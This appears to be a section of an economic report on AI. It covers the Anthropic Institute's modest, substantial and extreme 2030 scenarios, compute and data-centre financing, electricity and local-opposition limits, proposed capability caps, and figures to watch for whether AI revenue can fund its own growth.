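*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates how different assumptions about AI would affect the American economy by 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research group on the effects of AI. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect, how widely businesses use it, how much it improves each task, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how much new work appears for people. The model then calculates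 output, wages and unemployment. The table's task shares come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI does | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Unemployment | Up by a tenth of a point | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

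In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy is growing by 15% a year, and workers' share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers led to results close to the substantial scenario. Moll and Imas, whose baseline is 4% to 5% growth, point out that only the extreme scenario reaches double digits.

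The model leaves out most of what this report calls the loop. It relies on assumptions about how AI will improve instead of calculating this from research and investment, and it doesn't separate compute from other kinds of capital. In the model, AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas, but research still depends on physical tasks, so the faster discovery adds well under 1% to output per worker in all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems". The model can be used to estimate how such systems would affect the economy if they arrived by 2030, but not to predict whether they will.

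Other omissions could make the model's results too high or too low. The model applies AI only to cognitive work, so rapid progress in robotics would add to growth. It also leaves out two things that could lower growth: financial crises and the harm to businesses when unemployed workers spend less. Both would matter with unemployment near 12%.

Even in the extreme scenario, growth alone would pay for little additional compute. An economy 32% larger could spend 32% more on AI without raising AI's share of output, but Anthropic's compute spending currently grows by that much in about ten weeks. The shift of income from workers to owners of capital would matter more. If workers' share of the larger economy's income falls to 45%, owners of capital would receive about 1.8 times what they would without AI, and they could invest much of it in chips.

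### Power, local opposition and limits on pace

Companies also have to turn money into working data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. Adding ten gigawatts at $50 billion each would cost $500 billion.

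Electricity supply may be harder to expand than budgets. A Stanford course page on AI infrastructure lists energy capacity as the tightest bottleneck, growing 15% a year while compute demand grows 310%. Usable compute can grow faster than the 15% a year the page concludes, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity and AI companies can take a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI's and Anthropic's power capacity will each grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3 in 2026. But AI companies can increase their share only until other electricity users, or their elected representatives, object.

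Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. That $85 billion is about a ninth of what the four largest spenders planned to invest in 2026 alone, so opposition has not yet slowed total investment much. It could slow investment more if it spread to the places that still have spare power. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) lists slower data-centre construction after the Democrats' midterm victory among investors' worries.

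AI companies have also proposed limits on themselves. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) notes that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

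A limit on capability would probably weaken the money loop more than the software loop, because customers seem to pay mainly for new abilities. Labs could still make a permitted model cheaper and run more copies of it, so the software loop could continue as a labour explosion of the kind Ord describes. A limit on compute or electricity would slow both loops.

### Figures to watch

Several published figures will show whether AI's gains are starting to pay for its growth. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, or about 41% a quarter. When revenue grows faster than that, as it did in the third quarter, customers pay for a rising share of the compute. If revenue growth falls below 41% a quarter and growth in compute spending doesn't slow, investors have to make up the difference.

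| Figure | Recent value | Sign that gains are paying for more AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth | 47% | Stays above the growth of its compute spending |
| Price that businesses pay per token | Down 41% from March to September 2026 | They buy more than 1.7 times as many tokens after such a fall |
| Large technology companies' capital spending and cloud revenue | Up about 80% and 43% a year | Revenue catches up without a cut in investment |
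| Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta | Negative | Turns positive while investment is still rising |

Productivity statistics will take longer to become informative. In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, almost all the differences appear after 2027. From 2028 to 2030, AI would add an average of about half a percentage point a year to growth in the modest scenario, nearly 3 points in the substantial one and nearly 10 in the extreme one. Productivity growth of 2.1% in 2026 is compatible with all three.
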